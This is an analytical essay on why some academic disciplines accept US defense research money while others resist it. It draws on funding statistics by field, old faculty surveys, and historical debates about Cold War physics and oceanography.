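# Why some scientific disciplines resist defense money while others accept it

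## What is defense money, and what counts as refusing it?

Academic disciplines differ widely in how they treat research money from military and intelligence agencies. Aerospace engineers and computer scientists in the United States get a large part of their federal funding from these agencies. Anthropologists have argued for about a century over whether to accept such money. Psychologists took a middle course. In 2015 the American Psychological Association, their largest professional society, barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations, but psychologists continued to accept military grants. Attitudes also vary by country, and many Japanese and German scientists have refused the kind of money that their American colleagues routinely take.

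Defense money is research funding from a defense ministry, an armed service or an intelligence agency, whatever the purpose of the research. Breast cancer research counts when the US Defense Department pays for it, which it does every year because Congress puts money for it in the defense budget. Warhead research at US Department of Energy laboratories does not count, although its purpose is military.

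### Who pays

The largest source of defense money is the United States Department of Defense, which has also been called the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025. It accounted for half of all federal research and development spending in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Most of that money does not go to universities. The largest category in 2025, at $51.8 billion, paid for upgrades to systems that the armed forces already use or are about to buy in quantity.

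Professors mostly deal with the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. These offices publish broad calls for proposals, usually with rolling deadlines, and a program officer judges whether an idea fits what the service wants. UC Davis' guide for its own applicants, *Department of Defense (DOD)*, advises them to build relationships with program officers. In fiscal 2025 the Navy had about $613 million for basic research, and the Air Force and the Army had a little over $500 million each, according to preliminary figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

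At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), by contrast, a program manager typically sets a technical goal and picks teams from universities and companies to pursue it for a few years. The government founded the agency as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to pay for high-risk research. Its research budget in 2025 was about $4.1 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, though much of that goes to work well beyond basic research.

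The intelligence agencies have a counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, and IARPA (2026) lists academia among the groups it wants to reach, along with businesses and individual developers. It is hard to know how much intelligence money reaches campuses, and public totals are probably too low. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics notes that it could not identify some federal sources in its survey of university research, either for security reasons or because the original source was unknown.

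Outside the United States, defense ministries usually pay for such research themselves or through their own agencies. Britain's ministry has done so for decades, while Japan's opened its first competitive grant program for universities and companies only in 2015.

### Grants, contracts and budget codes

Defense money reaches a university as a grant or as a contract. Under the federal rule reproduced in Washington University in St. Louis's *What is a Federal Contract?*, the government uses a contract when it is mainly buying something for its own direct use, and a grant when it is supporting research that serves some other public purpose. (A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency takes a larger part in the work.) The difference matters when a project fails. The University of Pittsburgh explains that a scientist on a grant who works diligently but misses the aim usually suffers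 nothing worse than a weaker case for the next grant. A contractor, by contrast, has promised to deliver a product or a service.

The Defense Department also classifies its research by how close it is to use, and people in the field refer to the categories by code. If the Navy wanted to see through fog, a study of how light scatters off water droplets, with no device in mind, would be 6.1. Working out whether a sensor could use that scattering would be 6.2, and flying a prototype on a helicopter would be 6.3. The amounts below come from the department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), its published list of research accounts.

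| Code | Name | Fiscal 2026 budget | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | $2.40 billion | Open, unless classified |
| 6.2 | Applied research | $7.94 billion | Open if done on a campus, with rare exceptions |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | $17.48 billion | No presumption of openness; the terms of the award decide |

The Defense Department's basic research category, known as 6.1, covers study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", but only in fields that bear on long-term national security needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Science and Technology Funding* (2018). So a scientist can truthfully describe a project as driven purely by curiosity while the program officer truthfully describes it as an investment in future weapons, and critics have long disputed how much the label means. Universities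 do nearly half of the department's basic research. They also do a good deal of its applied work. In 2024 they spent about $10 billion of its money, several times the whole 6.1 budget.

### When researchers may publish

Scientists may share the results of classified research only with people the government has cleared. Such research is rarer on campuses than outsiders tend to assume. President Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985) made classification the government's tool for controlling the results of federally funded fundamental research, and told agencies to decide whether to classify work before making an award. If they do not classify it, they may not restrict its publication except where a statute allows it.

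A later Defense Department memorandum gives this protection to all 6.1 research, whether a university or a company performs it. It also protects 6.2 research on a university campus, except in rare cases where the results would probably reveal the performance of military systems or critical manufacturing methods. It does not protect 6.3 work. Officials have defended limits on publishing contract research by arguing that such research is often applied or advanced and may lead to future weapons.

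Defense money comes with conditions even when the research can be published openly, and those conditions grew in 2026. In January, the Defense Department announced security measures for the fundamental research it funds. Reviewers can now flag a proposal, attach conditions to it or reject it because of an applicant's foreign funding, patents or recruitment ties, according to Northwestern University's notice to faculty, *Department of War issues updated risk matrix for fundamental research*. Later that year, the department ordered certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations by August 31, and to end the problematic ones, to stay eligible for funding. A researcher with close colleagues in China might refuse the money because of these conditions alone, without objecting to the military.

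### Three kinds of refusal

People who say that a discipline "refuses military money" can mean quite different things.

Some scientists refuse a funder, taking nothing from an agency whatever the project. The American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, for example, has for decades declined military funding for his research on artificial intelligence. Others refuse a particular project, as thousands of American scientists did in the mid-1980s when they pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. A profession can also refuse a role by barring its members from one kind of work, whoever pays for it. The clearest example is the psychologists' ban on interrogations.

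Some forms of refusal require much more sacrifice than others. A laboratory that refuses a funder may lose its income. Scientists who boycott a new program give up only money they might have received, and they can keep other grants from the same department. A ban on a role may affect a few dozen people in a society of many thousands, and the other members can vote for it without giving up anything. A strongly worded statement from a professional society is therefore weak evidence that its members have made a sacrifice.

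Refusal can also come from an individual, a department or a university. An individual can choose not to apply, which usually leaves no record. A department can agree not to bid, or can hire people who have no use for the money. The university has the most power, because in the United States it normally signs for an award, so its administrators can block one that a professor has already won. Many American universities take defense money but keep classified research off campus, which amounts to refusing one class of projects. Some German universities go further with a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. Such a clause is hard to apply to dual-use research, which can serve both civilian and military ends, as the fog study above could.

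A professional society can issue statements, write ethics codes and expel members, but it cannot stop a grant, and its rules no longer bind anyone who leaves. A national academy has the widest audience and usually the least direct power. The Science Council of Japan declared in 1950 that scientists should never take part in research for war, but the declaration had force only where universities and researchers chose to follow it.

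### Why a small share does not prove refusal

A discipline's defense share, the percentage of its federal research spending at universities that the Defense Department pays for, is a convenient measure of its dependence on defense money but a poor measure of refusal. In 2024 the share was 44 percent in computer science and only 5 percent in the life sciences, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Yet the life sciences spent more defense money, $1.85 billion against $1.15 billion. Their share is small because the federal health department supplies more than four fifths of the federal money that universities spend on them. Anthropologists have quarreled over military work for a century, yet their discipline's defense share was slightly higher than that of the life sciences, which nobody would describe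 as boycotting defense money.

Some scientists have no defense money because the military does not want their work, or stops wanting it, rather than because they refused it. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut defense basic research from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion. In the Army's part, funding for university research initiatives would fall from $105 million to $63 million. The separate line for basic research in artificial intelligence and machine learning, worth $17 million in 2026, would disappear, though the Defense Department may fund similar work under another heading. Congress may not agree to the cuts. For 2026 the administration proposed $2.07 billion for basic research, and Congress enacted $2.35 billion. But if the cuts go through, fewer scientists will hold Army grants, even if none refuse them.

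Showing refusal requires evidence that money was offered and that people turned it down because of who was paying or what the work was for. This evidence could be a returned grant, a signed pledge from people who could have won the money, or a well-funded call that qualified researchers publicly shunned. Likewise, a high share of defense money doesn't prove that a discipline broadly accepts it, because the money may go to a few large laboratories while most of the discipline stays out.

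### Five explanations and what they predict

Five explanations could account for the differences that remain once demand is out of the way.

- Equipment costs: research that needs accelerators, wind tunnels or large computers costs more than universities can pay, and the military is one of the few customers rich enough to buy such things. If this is right, the disciplines with the dearest apparatus should accept most readily, theorists should refuse more often than experimenters in the same discipline, and acceptance should weaken as equipment gets cheaper.
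- Alternative funders: scientists can afford to refuse when a civilian source, such as a science agency, a health agency, a foundation or a company, will pay for the same research. Refusals should then cluster in the places and decades where civilian money is plentiful, and fade when it dries up.
- Professional identity: disciplines teach their members different duties, so that an anthropologist who depends on the trust of the people under study has more to lose from a military sponsor than an engineer who solves problems for clients. Refusal should then fall on the tasks that break those duties, even when the money is small or other funders are scarce, and the same discipline should draw similar lines in different countries.
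- Past scandal: an episode in which defense work harmed people or disgraced colleagues leaves behind rules, and members who remember why the rules exist. Refusal should then come after the scandal, target the kind of work that caused it, and be weaker in neighboring disciplines that had no such episode.
- The politics of members: some disciplines attract people who distrust the military, and those people vote accordingly. Refusal should then follow members' opinions, rising during unpopular wars and under presidents they dislike, whatever the equipment costs.

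These causes often occur together, which makes them hard to separate. Anthropology has cheap equipment, a strong sense of duty to the people it studies, a history of scandal and left-leaning members, so almost any of the five causes could explain its resistance. Comparisons are more useful when the cases differ in one factor and are alike in most others. Physicists in Japan and the United States needed much the same machines after 1945, so equipment costs alone cannot explain why their institutions responded to the military so differently.

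## How much defense money does each discipline take, and what do its members think of it?

The best figures on how much defense money each discipline takes come from the *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey* (2025), which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) conducts every year. NCSES asks every American university with at least $150,000 of research spending how much it spent in each field and how much of that came from each federal agency. For fiscal year 2024, which ran from July 2023 to June 2024 at most universities, 881 of 925 institutions answered. NCSES estimated the missing amounts, which came to 0.4 percent of the national total.

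Evidence on what the members of each discipline think about the money is much thinner, and most of it is old.

### Defense shares in 2024

In 2024, universities spent $2,597.4 million of federal money on computer and information sciences. The Defense Department provided $1,150.8 million of it, or 44.3 percent.

The table shows the same calculation for eleven other disciplines, using the same NCSES data. The last column divides defense money by universities' total spending on the discipline, including money from states, companies, foundations and the universities themselves. Those totals come from NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026).

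| Discipline | Defense money ($ millions) | All federal money ($ millions) | Defense share | Defense money as a percentage of all research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | 1,063.6 | 1,580.0 | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,939.4 | 3,231.3 | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| Computer science | 1,150.8 | 2,597.4 | 44.3% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 201.5 | 727.3 | 27.7% | 17.3% |
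| Physics | 495.7 | 2,207.8 | 22.5% | 16.0% |
| Oceanography | 165.9 | 954.9 | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| Political science | 17.1 | 124.0 | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Chemistry | 155.6 | 1,524.6 | 10.2% | 6.2% |
| Psychology | 62.6 | 1,027.2 | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Anthropology | 3.1 | 56.2 | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Biology | 505.9 | 12,589.4 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Astronomy | 27.9 | 722.9 | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| All fields | 10,173.9 | 64,639.9 | 15.7% | 8.7% |

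Engineers spend more than half of the defense money that reaches universities, but the defense share varies widely among engineering fields. It is 61.2 percent in industrial engineering and 49.9 percent in mechanical engineering. Civil engineering's share, 15.2 percent, is slightly below the average for all fields. Bioengineering's is 14.1 percent, because the federal health department pays for most of that field. A general willingness among engineers to work for the military can't explain differences this large.

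At the bottom of the table, astronomy has a lower defense share than anthropology, although it is not known as a center of resistance in the United States. NASA supplies 73 percent of astronomers' federal money, so little comes from other agencies. Anthropologists get half of theirs from the National Science Foundation and only $3.1 million nationwide from defense. Losing $1 million of that would bring their defense share level with astronomy's, so one or two grants could change the order.

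The ranking also depends on whether defense money is measured as a share of federal research funding or of all research spending. The federal government pays for less than a third of anthropology research, and universities pay for 54 percent from their own funds, the highest proportion of any field in science and engineering. When all spending is counted, anthropology's defense share drops below those of biology and astronomy. Political science's share falls even more, from 13.8 percent to 2.9 percent. Defense money makes up 11.4 percent of federal research funding for the humanities, a higher share than in chemistry, but only because the government funds so little humanities research. It is less than 1 percent of what universities spend on the humanities.

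The defense share is a fair guide to how much research depends on the military in disciplines funded mainly by federal grants, such as physics and aerospace engineering, but it greatly exaggerates that dependence in disciplines whose members mostly rely on university money.

### Ten years of growth

Universities spent $4.9 billion of Defense Department money in 2014 and $10.2 billion in 2024, according to NCSES, an increase of roughly 60 percent after inflation. Before adjusting for inflation, defense money grew by 106 percent and federal research money from all agencies by 70 percent, so the defense share of federal research money across all fields rose from 13.0 to 15.7 percent.

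In 2014 the National Science Foundation funded slightly more university research than the Defense Department did. The Defense Department passed it in 2016, and by 2024 was spending $3 billion a year more. This matters because the National Science Foundation is the usual alternative for mathematicians, computer scientists and anthropologists who want to avoid defense money.

The growth need not mean a change of heart on campus, because the Defense Department simply had more money to give.

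The growth has continued at some universities. NCSES released its fiscal 2025 data in November 2026, and UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026) reports $393 million in defense-funded research at the University of Texas at Austin, up from $249 million a year earlier. That $144 million increase is more than twice what psychologists nationwide spent in Defense Department money in 2024.

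### What distorts the shares

Ten universities spent 47 percent of defense money in 2024, and two of them, Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech, spent 27 percent.

The effect on a discipline's share is clearest in mathematics. Johns Hopkins spent $117.0 million of the field's $201.5 million in defense money, or 58 percent, according to NCSES. Its Applied Physics Laboratory, a large research organization in Maryland that works mostly for the Defense Department, accounted for $1,735.7 million of the university's $1,835.1 million in defense money. NCSES doesn't divide the laboratory's spending by field. But the rest of Johns Hopkins had only $99.4 million in defense money for all its departments, including medicine, so the laboratory probably spent nearly all of the mathematics money.

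Without Johns Hopkins's defense money, the defense share of mathematics funding would fall from 27.7 percent to 13.8 percent, the same share as in political science. Penn State and the Air Force Institute of Technology, the Air Force's own graduate school, account for another $29 million. All the other mathematicians and statisticians in the country shared about $55 million. The typical mathematics professor is therefore much less involved with the military than one would guess from the 27.7 percent figure.

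Computer science's defense share depends less on Johns Hopkins. The university spent a fifth of the field's defense money, but leaving it out lowers the share only from 44.3 to 39.0 percent. Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California, Penn State and Carnegie Mellon each spent more than $60 million.

The Defense Department has long-term arrangements with 15 university laboratories like the one at Johns Hopkins, and calls them University Affiliated Research Centers. The one at Texas develops the sonar aboard every US Navy submarine, UT News reports. Growth at these laboratories can also mask a decline in research spending elsewhere in a university. Penn State (2026) announced a record year in which its total research spending grew by $32 million. Spending at its largely defense-funded Applied Research Laboratory grew by $48 million, so research spending in the rest of the university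 must have fallen.

The figures for medicine are misleading for a different reason. Universities spent $1,272 million of defense money on health sciences in 2024. Much of this paid for medical research that Congress directs the Defense Department to fund, such as the breast cancer program. NCSES records which agency paid but not which program, so its tables don't show exactly how much. A cancer researcher who applies for such a grant is hardly making a decision about the military.

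The military's own medical school, the Uniformed Services University of the Health Sciences, accounts for 24 percent of the defense money in the life sciences and 28 percent in psychology. Psychology and anthropology have very different reputations for resistance, but their defense shares are close. Without the school, psychology's share would be about 4.5 percent, below anthropology's.

Universities have to sort their projects into NCSES's fields, which often don't match their departments. The University of Michigan reported $43,000 of defense money in computer science and $63.6 million in engineering, and the University of California, Berkeley, reported $19,000 and $31.9 million. The computer science figures are implausibly low. Both universities have taught computer science as part of engineering, and they most likely reported the grants there. Similarly, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution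 put two thirds of its defense money under engineering. Computer science and oceanography therefore probably received more defense money than the table shows. Defense money might not be a larger share of their funding, though, because these institutions may have reported the same researchers' civilian grants as engineering too.

The university figures exclude federally funded research and development centers, which are run by universities, nonprofit organizations and companies and which NCSES surveys separately. These centers spent $7.1 billion of Defense Department money in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures from federal agencies*. One of them is the Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Defense Department. Its exclusion is why MIT ranks only thirteenth among universities for defense money, with $135 million,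 despite its long history of military research.

The broad pattern would hold under any plausible correction. Aerospace engineering would not fall to the level of chemistry, and biology would not rise to the level of computer science. But small gaps among disciplines in the lower half of the table mean very little, and a correction might erase or reverse the gap between mathematics and physics.

### What do members think?

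The largest survey to ask American professors about military research dates from 1969. The Carnegie Commission on Higher Education paid for it, and the Survey Research Center at Berkeley carried it out. The researchers grouped institutions by type, enrollment and spending per student, selected about 300 of them, and included every faculty member there (Trow 1984, *Carnegie Commission National Survey of Higher Education*). They sent out about 100,000 questionnaires and got 60,447 back.

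Physics Today's *Survey finds physicists on the left* (1972) reported that 31 percent of physicists in a faculty survey approved of classified weapons research on campus, based on an analysis by the political scientist Everett Ladd and the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. The sample included about 1,700 physicists, so the sampling error is only two or three points either way. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because 40 percent of the faculty did not reply and may have held different views.

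Ladd and Lipset also looked at the most successful physicists, defined as those at elite universities with ten or more publications in the previous two years. Only 20 percent of this group approved of classified weapons research on campus, though they arguably had the most to gain from military patrons. Youth doesn't explain their views, since only 2 percent of them were under 30, compared with 15 percent of all physics faculty.

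However, the question was only about classified weapons research on campus. A physicist could object to that and still take an unclassified Navy grant to study superconductors, and many universities later adopted roughly this position. The 31 percent is best read as a low estimate of how many physicists accepted defense money in some form, though we can't tell from the survey how low it is.

The same figure for engineers, chemists and anthropologists would be useful. Professors in those fields also answered the questionnaire, but the published accounts don't report their answers on weapons research. The *Faculty Opinion Survey* (1970), a summary in a political science journal, covers 29 disciplines but gives only their answers on Vietnam, student protest, voting and religion. *Physics Today* gives the weapons answers only for physicists.

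Later surveys each cover only one group. Researchers have surveyed more than 200 cognitive neuroscientists about the security uses of their work, and others have surveyed Japanese astronomers and AI professionals about military research. The surveys used different questions at different times, so they can't show whether one discipline is more willing than another to accept defense money.

General surveys of scientists now have trouble getting responses. In 2025 the geographer Jack Sommer repeated a 1988 survey of American scientists with the help of a think tank and Sigma Xi, a scientific honor society. They contacted 1,432 Sigma Xi members, and 169 (12 percent) responded, according to the James G. Martin Center's *The Scientific Mind* (2025). If those 169 came evenly from ten disciplines, each discipline would have about 17, and the margin of error on any percentage would be about 24 points.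 A survey of that size could not have distinguished the 31 percent of all physicists in 1969 from the 20 percent of the most successful ones.

For most of the disciplines in the table, there seems to be no good survey of what members think of defense money today. Aerospace engineers, for example, may be enthusiastic about it, or they may be indifferent and apply where the money is. Claims about a discipline's attitude usually rest on statements from its professional society and from members who speak up, who may favor defense money more or less than their colleagues do.

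### Do a discipline's politics predict its defense share?

A popular explanation for these differences is that engineers are conservative, anthropologists are left-wing, and each group treats the Pentagon accordingly. The Carnegie survey allows a rough test because it recorded whether professors said they had voted for the Democrat Hubert Humphrey or the Republican Richard Nixon in the 1968 presidential election. The table below gives the number of Humphrey voters for each Nixon voter, the percentage of professors who wanted to withdraw from Vietnam immediately, and the defense share in 2024. The first two figures come from the *Faculty Opinion Survey*.

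| Discipline | Humphrey voters per Nixon voter, 1968 | Wanted immediate withdrawal, 1969 | Defense share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.5 | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Engineering (all) | 0.7 | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| Medicine and health | 1.1 | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| Geology | 1.1 | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| Biology | 1.5 | 17.8% | 4.0% |
| Chemistry | 1.6 | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| Mathematics | 1.9 | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| Physics | 2.6 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
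| Economics | 3.4 | 22.3% | 2.8% |
| Psychology | 4.7 | 26.7% | 6.1% |
| Anthropology | 5.6 | 35.8% | 5.6% |
| Political science | 6.0 | 22.5% | 13.8% |
| Sociology | 8.7 | 35.2% | 5.7% |

The idea that more conservative disciplines take more defense money fits engineering, anthropology and sociology, but almost no others. Professors of agriculture were the most pro-Nixon group in the table and the least likely to want an immediate withdrawal from Vietnam, yet their field has the lowest defense share. Physicists were well to the left of chemists but have more than twice the share. Economists voted for Nixon more often than any other social scientists in the table, yet they have the lowest share of the five social sciences, while political scientists, who were among the strongest Humphrey supporters, have the highest.

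Across these thirteen disciplines, the rank correlation between Nixon voting and defense share is 0.01. A value of 1 would mean that a discipline with more Nixon voters always had a higher defense share, and 0 would mean no relation. Without agriculture, the correlation rises to 0.29, which is still weak and, with only twelve disciplines, could easily be chance.

The test is crude because the votes and the budgets are 55 years apart, and both the politics of these disciplines and their funding may have changed a great deal since. Current party registration would be a better measure of politics than an election that most of today's professors are too young to remember. But it would not remove the main difficulty, which is that defense shares depend so much on what the military wants and on who else pays. For example, the Agriculture Department supplies 65 percent of the federal money for agricultural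 research, and would do so however agronomists voted.

The part of the pattern that fits has other explanations. The Defense Department buys aircraft, radios and software, so it needs engineers more than it needs sociologists. It's also possible that a discipline's clients shape its politics, rather than the other way around. Ladd and Lipset suggested something like this to explain why physicists were further left than other natural scientists. They argued that physicists had little to do with business. Only 2 percent had received support from private industry in the previous year, against 10 percent of chemists. Students who dislike the military might also avoid aerospace engineering, in which case politics would affect which discipline people choose but have little effect on those already in it.

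Politics could still shape opinions within a discipline, and the 1969 results give that explanation more support. The most successful physicists were further left than their colleagues. Among them, 81 percent opposed the administration's policy in Vietnam, compared with 67 percent of all physics faculty. They were also less likely to approve of classified weapons research on campus, as the political explanation predicts. But professors at elite universities also had the best chance of getting civilian grants, so they could more easily refuse defense money on principle.

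Ladd and Lipset also found that, in every discipline, professors who had been paid consultants to a federal agency in the previous year were somewhat more liberal than the rank and file. This weakens the political explanation. The agencies included civilian ones, so the finding isn't direct evidence about the military, but it suggests that opposing the government's policies did not stop many professors from working for it, even at the height of the Vietnam War.

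Lipset doubted that money had much to do with physicists' politics. When *Physics Today* asked whether physicists would become less liberal as funding cuts pushed them toward industry, he replied that their views depended on the kind of people they were and wouldn't be affected by "the so-called practicalities". He also thought that theorists in any field were more drawn to idealistic or extreme politics than experimenters were, although the questionnaire had not separated the two groups. Even if theoretical physicists were more hostile to weapons research, the reason might be either their politics or their smaller need for funding, since they worked with paper and a blackboard while experimenters needed accelerators.

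## Does the cost of equipment explain why American physics accepted?

In the early 1950s, American physicists relied on military and atomic-energy agencies for funding far more heavily than they do today. The usual explanation is that their equipment was expensive. This accounts fairly well for the funding of accelerators, the machines that smash particles into a target or each other, and of the ships that oceanographers needed in the same years. It is a poor explanation for the funding of logicians and graduate students, who cost little.

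### How the war gave physics new patrons

The federal government paid for little university research before the Second World War, according to David Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, in an interview with the Nuclear Museum. During the war, physicists helped produce microwave radar, the proximity fuse and the atomic bomb, and by 1945 many scientists and politicians wanted the government to keep paying for research.

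They disagreed about who should be in charge. According to the historian Daniel Kevles in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), Vannevar Bush, the electrical engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, wanted a single civilian foundation to support basic research in all the major sciences, including those that mattered to the military. Bush opposed military domination of science in peacetime, partly because he wanted to limit the armed forces' influence on American life. He also thought independent civilians had better ideas, even about weapons.

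A physicist looking for a federal grant in 1947 could not have gone to the National Science Foundation, which Congress did not create until 1950. The Navy had opened the Office of Naval Research in 1946, with a mandate to encourage research for naval power and national security. In the same year, Congress had set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took charge of nuclear weapons.

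Even after 1950 the foundation had little money. It made its first research grants in February 1952, and the largest of the 28 awards was $50,000, according to the National Research Council's *Ocean Sciences at the National Sciences Foundation* (2000). The foundation's whole budget that year was $3.5 million. By fiscal 1953 the Korean War had pushed the defense research and development budget to $3.1 billion, more than four times its earlier level. Most of that paid for turning prototypes into finished weapons, but even a small fraction of it was far more than the foundation could offer.

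Some wartime laboratories continued their work in peacetime with military money. MIT had been the center of radar research, and after the war the three armed services paid for a new Research Laboratory of Electronics there to continue the basic work on microwaves. A military program also kept Columbia University's wartime radar laboratory going, according to *Amazing Light* in *Invention & Technology*. Many physicists therefore had to decide whether to stop taking military money, rather than whether to start.

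### What Forman's figures count

The best-known figures on this dependence come from the historian Paul Forman's 1987 study, *Behind Quantum Electronics*. According to a lecture by Kaiser (2020), Forman found that funding for basic physics research in the United States grew by a factor of 25 over about 15 years, from the eve of the war to the early 1950s. In 1949, defense-related agencies provided 96 percent of the money for basic physics research at universities. In 1954 they provided 98 percent, even though the National Science Foundation had opened in between.

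These percentages cover academic basic research, not industrial laboratories or applied work. They also combine money from the armed services with money from the Atomic Energy Commission. Kaiser's lecture slide labels it all "from military", which is less accurate. The commission's grants were not defense money, just as the Energy Department's are not today. The defense share of academic physics was therefore lower than 96 percent in 1949, but the combined figure doesn't show how much lower.

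The difference was probably large. Kevles estimates that in the 1950s the military supplied about a third of federal research and development money at large research universities, and the commission most of the rest. If physics resembled other fields, the commission paid for at least as much of it as the armed services did. The commission was also the main buyer of accelerators. Forman's 96 percent is therefore not comparable with the 22.5 percent defense share of physics in 2024, which leaves out the Energy Department.

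Combining the two sources still makes sense for Forman's purpose. The commission ran the nuclear weapons complex, and physicists in 1949 had almost no source of research money except agencies whose main business was national security.

### Did the money change physics?

Forman argued that the money changed what physicists did as well as how much they did. In his account, they drifted away from trying to understand the laws of nature and toward "gadgeteering", a preoccupation with devices and technical skill. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had".

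His main case was quantum electronics, the use of radiation from atoms and molecules to amplify microwaves or light, which produced the maser and the laser. Einstein published the underlying theory in 1917, but the postwar work was close to military needs from the start. The armed services wanted radar with shorter wavelengths, and the Columbia physicist Charles Townes wanted the same short waves to study molecules. According to Physics Today, the field took its name from "Quantum Electronics", a 1959 conference on the technological uses of these effects that the Office of Naval Research had asked Townes to organize. By early 1962, according to an assessment quoted in Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser*, almost every research agency in the armed services was supporting laser work or talking about it.

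Kevles accepted that military patronage was pervasive but denied that it had taken physics off course. He argued that officials listened to leading academic scientists about what was worth studying, and that physicists kept control of their own agenda. Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* describes a field that became more diverse between 1945 and 1957. Microelectronics flourished, but so did high-energy particle physics, which had little to do with weapons. The physicist Robert Wilson, seeking money for the Fermilab accelerator, later told Congress that such machines had no direct bearing on national defense.

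Kevles also argued that physics is whatever physicists do and that historians record what happened, so nobody can say that physics was "distorted" from a course it never took. This seems too strong. By the same reasoning, a historian could not say that Stalin's government distorted Soviet biology when it backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. We can say so because geneticists elsewhere carried on, and we can compare Soviet biology with their work. Forman's claim needs a similar comparison.

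In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), the historian Joan Lisa Bromberg tested the claim in the area of physics Forman had studied. She examined the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, and found that those who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. Her main example is Marlan Scully, whose applied and basic work contributed to each other.

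Bromberg's evidence shows that military money did not stop a physicist from thinking about foundations. But Forman's claim was about the whole discipline, and its balance could shift even while a few physicists did both kinds of work. Scully may have been unusual. He was also still a student in 1960, the last year that Forman's study covers, so we can't learn much from his case about the period when the agencies were most dominant.

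The two sides agree about who paid and that much of the work was useful to the military. They disagree about whether physicists would have chosen a different mix of problems with a different funder. That question can't be settled by looking at budgets or at one physicist's career.

Kaiser's own research comes closer, because it compares classrooms and countries. He calls Forman's analysis "dollar determinism" because it jumps from the source of the money to the content of the ideas without showing how one shaped the other. In his slides for the same lecture, *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020), he proposes a different mechanism, class size. In the mid-1950s, American graduate courses in quantum mechanics that still discussed what the theory meant averaged about 13 students and spent about 13 percent of their material on such questions. Courses that concentrated on calculation averaged about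 39 students and spent less than 3 percent. Textbooks in Canada and Britain, where enrollments had also surged, were similar to American ones. In Western Europe, classes stayed small and textbooks kept long sections on philosophy.

Kaiser also found no link between a department's teaching style and where its students went to work, which counts against the idea that professors trained people to suit military employers. But the American classes were so large mainly because the government wanted more physicists for national security. His evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Forman's thesis, that the money changed physics mostly by making classes larger.

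### Oceanographers and their ships

Oceanography is a good second case because its equipment was also expensive and because the historian Naomi Oreskes found a way around Kevles's objection. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), she looked for projects that scientists proposed but the Navy's priorities ruled out. Rejected proposals are part of what happened, so a historian can use them without imagining a different past.

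American oceanography had little money before the war. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had a scientific staff of eleven and paid for its first expedition, in 1940, with a $10,000 grant from the Geological Society of America. Woods Hole in Massachusetts had the only American research ship able to stay far out at sea for long, and the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for it. Then submarines brought the war to the deep ocean, and the Navy needed to know how sound travels through water and what the sea floor looks like.

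The cost explanation fits oceanography well. In 1959 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called for 70 new ships for research and surveying over ten years, at a total of $213 million, or about $3 million each. *Two Years of Turbulence Leading to a Quarter Century of Cooperation* (Byrne and Dinsmore, 2000) reports that the whole country spent about $9 million on basic ocean research in 1958, of which $8 million was federal. Universities, foundations, companies and states together therefore supplied about $1 million. If they had spent all of it on ships, they would have needed about three years to buy one at the average price.

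Ships were also expensive to run. Woods Hole expected to spend $3.5 million operating its ships and other craft in 1971. Buying ships was often cheap in the early years, since many were converted war surplus. Scripps used a seagoing tug, and the Lamont Geological Observatory at Columbia used a yacht built in 1923.

But biologists needed ships too, and the Navy gave them relatively little. John Knauss, who managed the Navy's oceanography contracts in 1949, judged that the National Science Foundation was the main funder of biological oceanography from the beginning (Knauss (2000), in *The Emergence of the National Science Foundation as a Supporter of Ocean Sciences*). A biologist collecting plankton in the Pacific needed much the same kind of ship as a physicist measuring temperature there, but they had different funders because the Navy had more use for the temperature data.

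The submersible *Alvin* fits the cost explanation even less well. The Navy paid for it to salvage things lost at sea and to help develop a listening system for detecting Soviet submarines. Oreskes writes that during the planning, few Woods Hole scientists could think of much scientific use for it. They came to need it only after it was built.

In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to study giant squid, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. The Navy had other priorities and rejected the project, and nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until 2004. Aldrich might have found nothing, and any funder with one submersible has to turn people away, so the pattern across many decisions is stronger evidence. Watkins and Ohnesorge, reviewing *Science on a Mission*, point out that the neglect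 of marine biology discouraged research on how the Navy's own technology harmed sea life.

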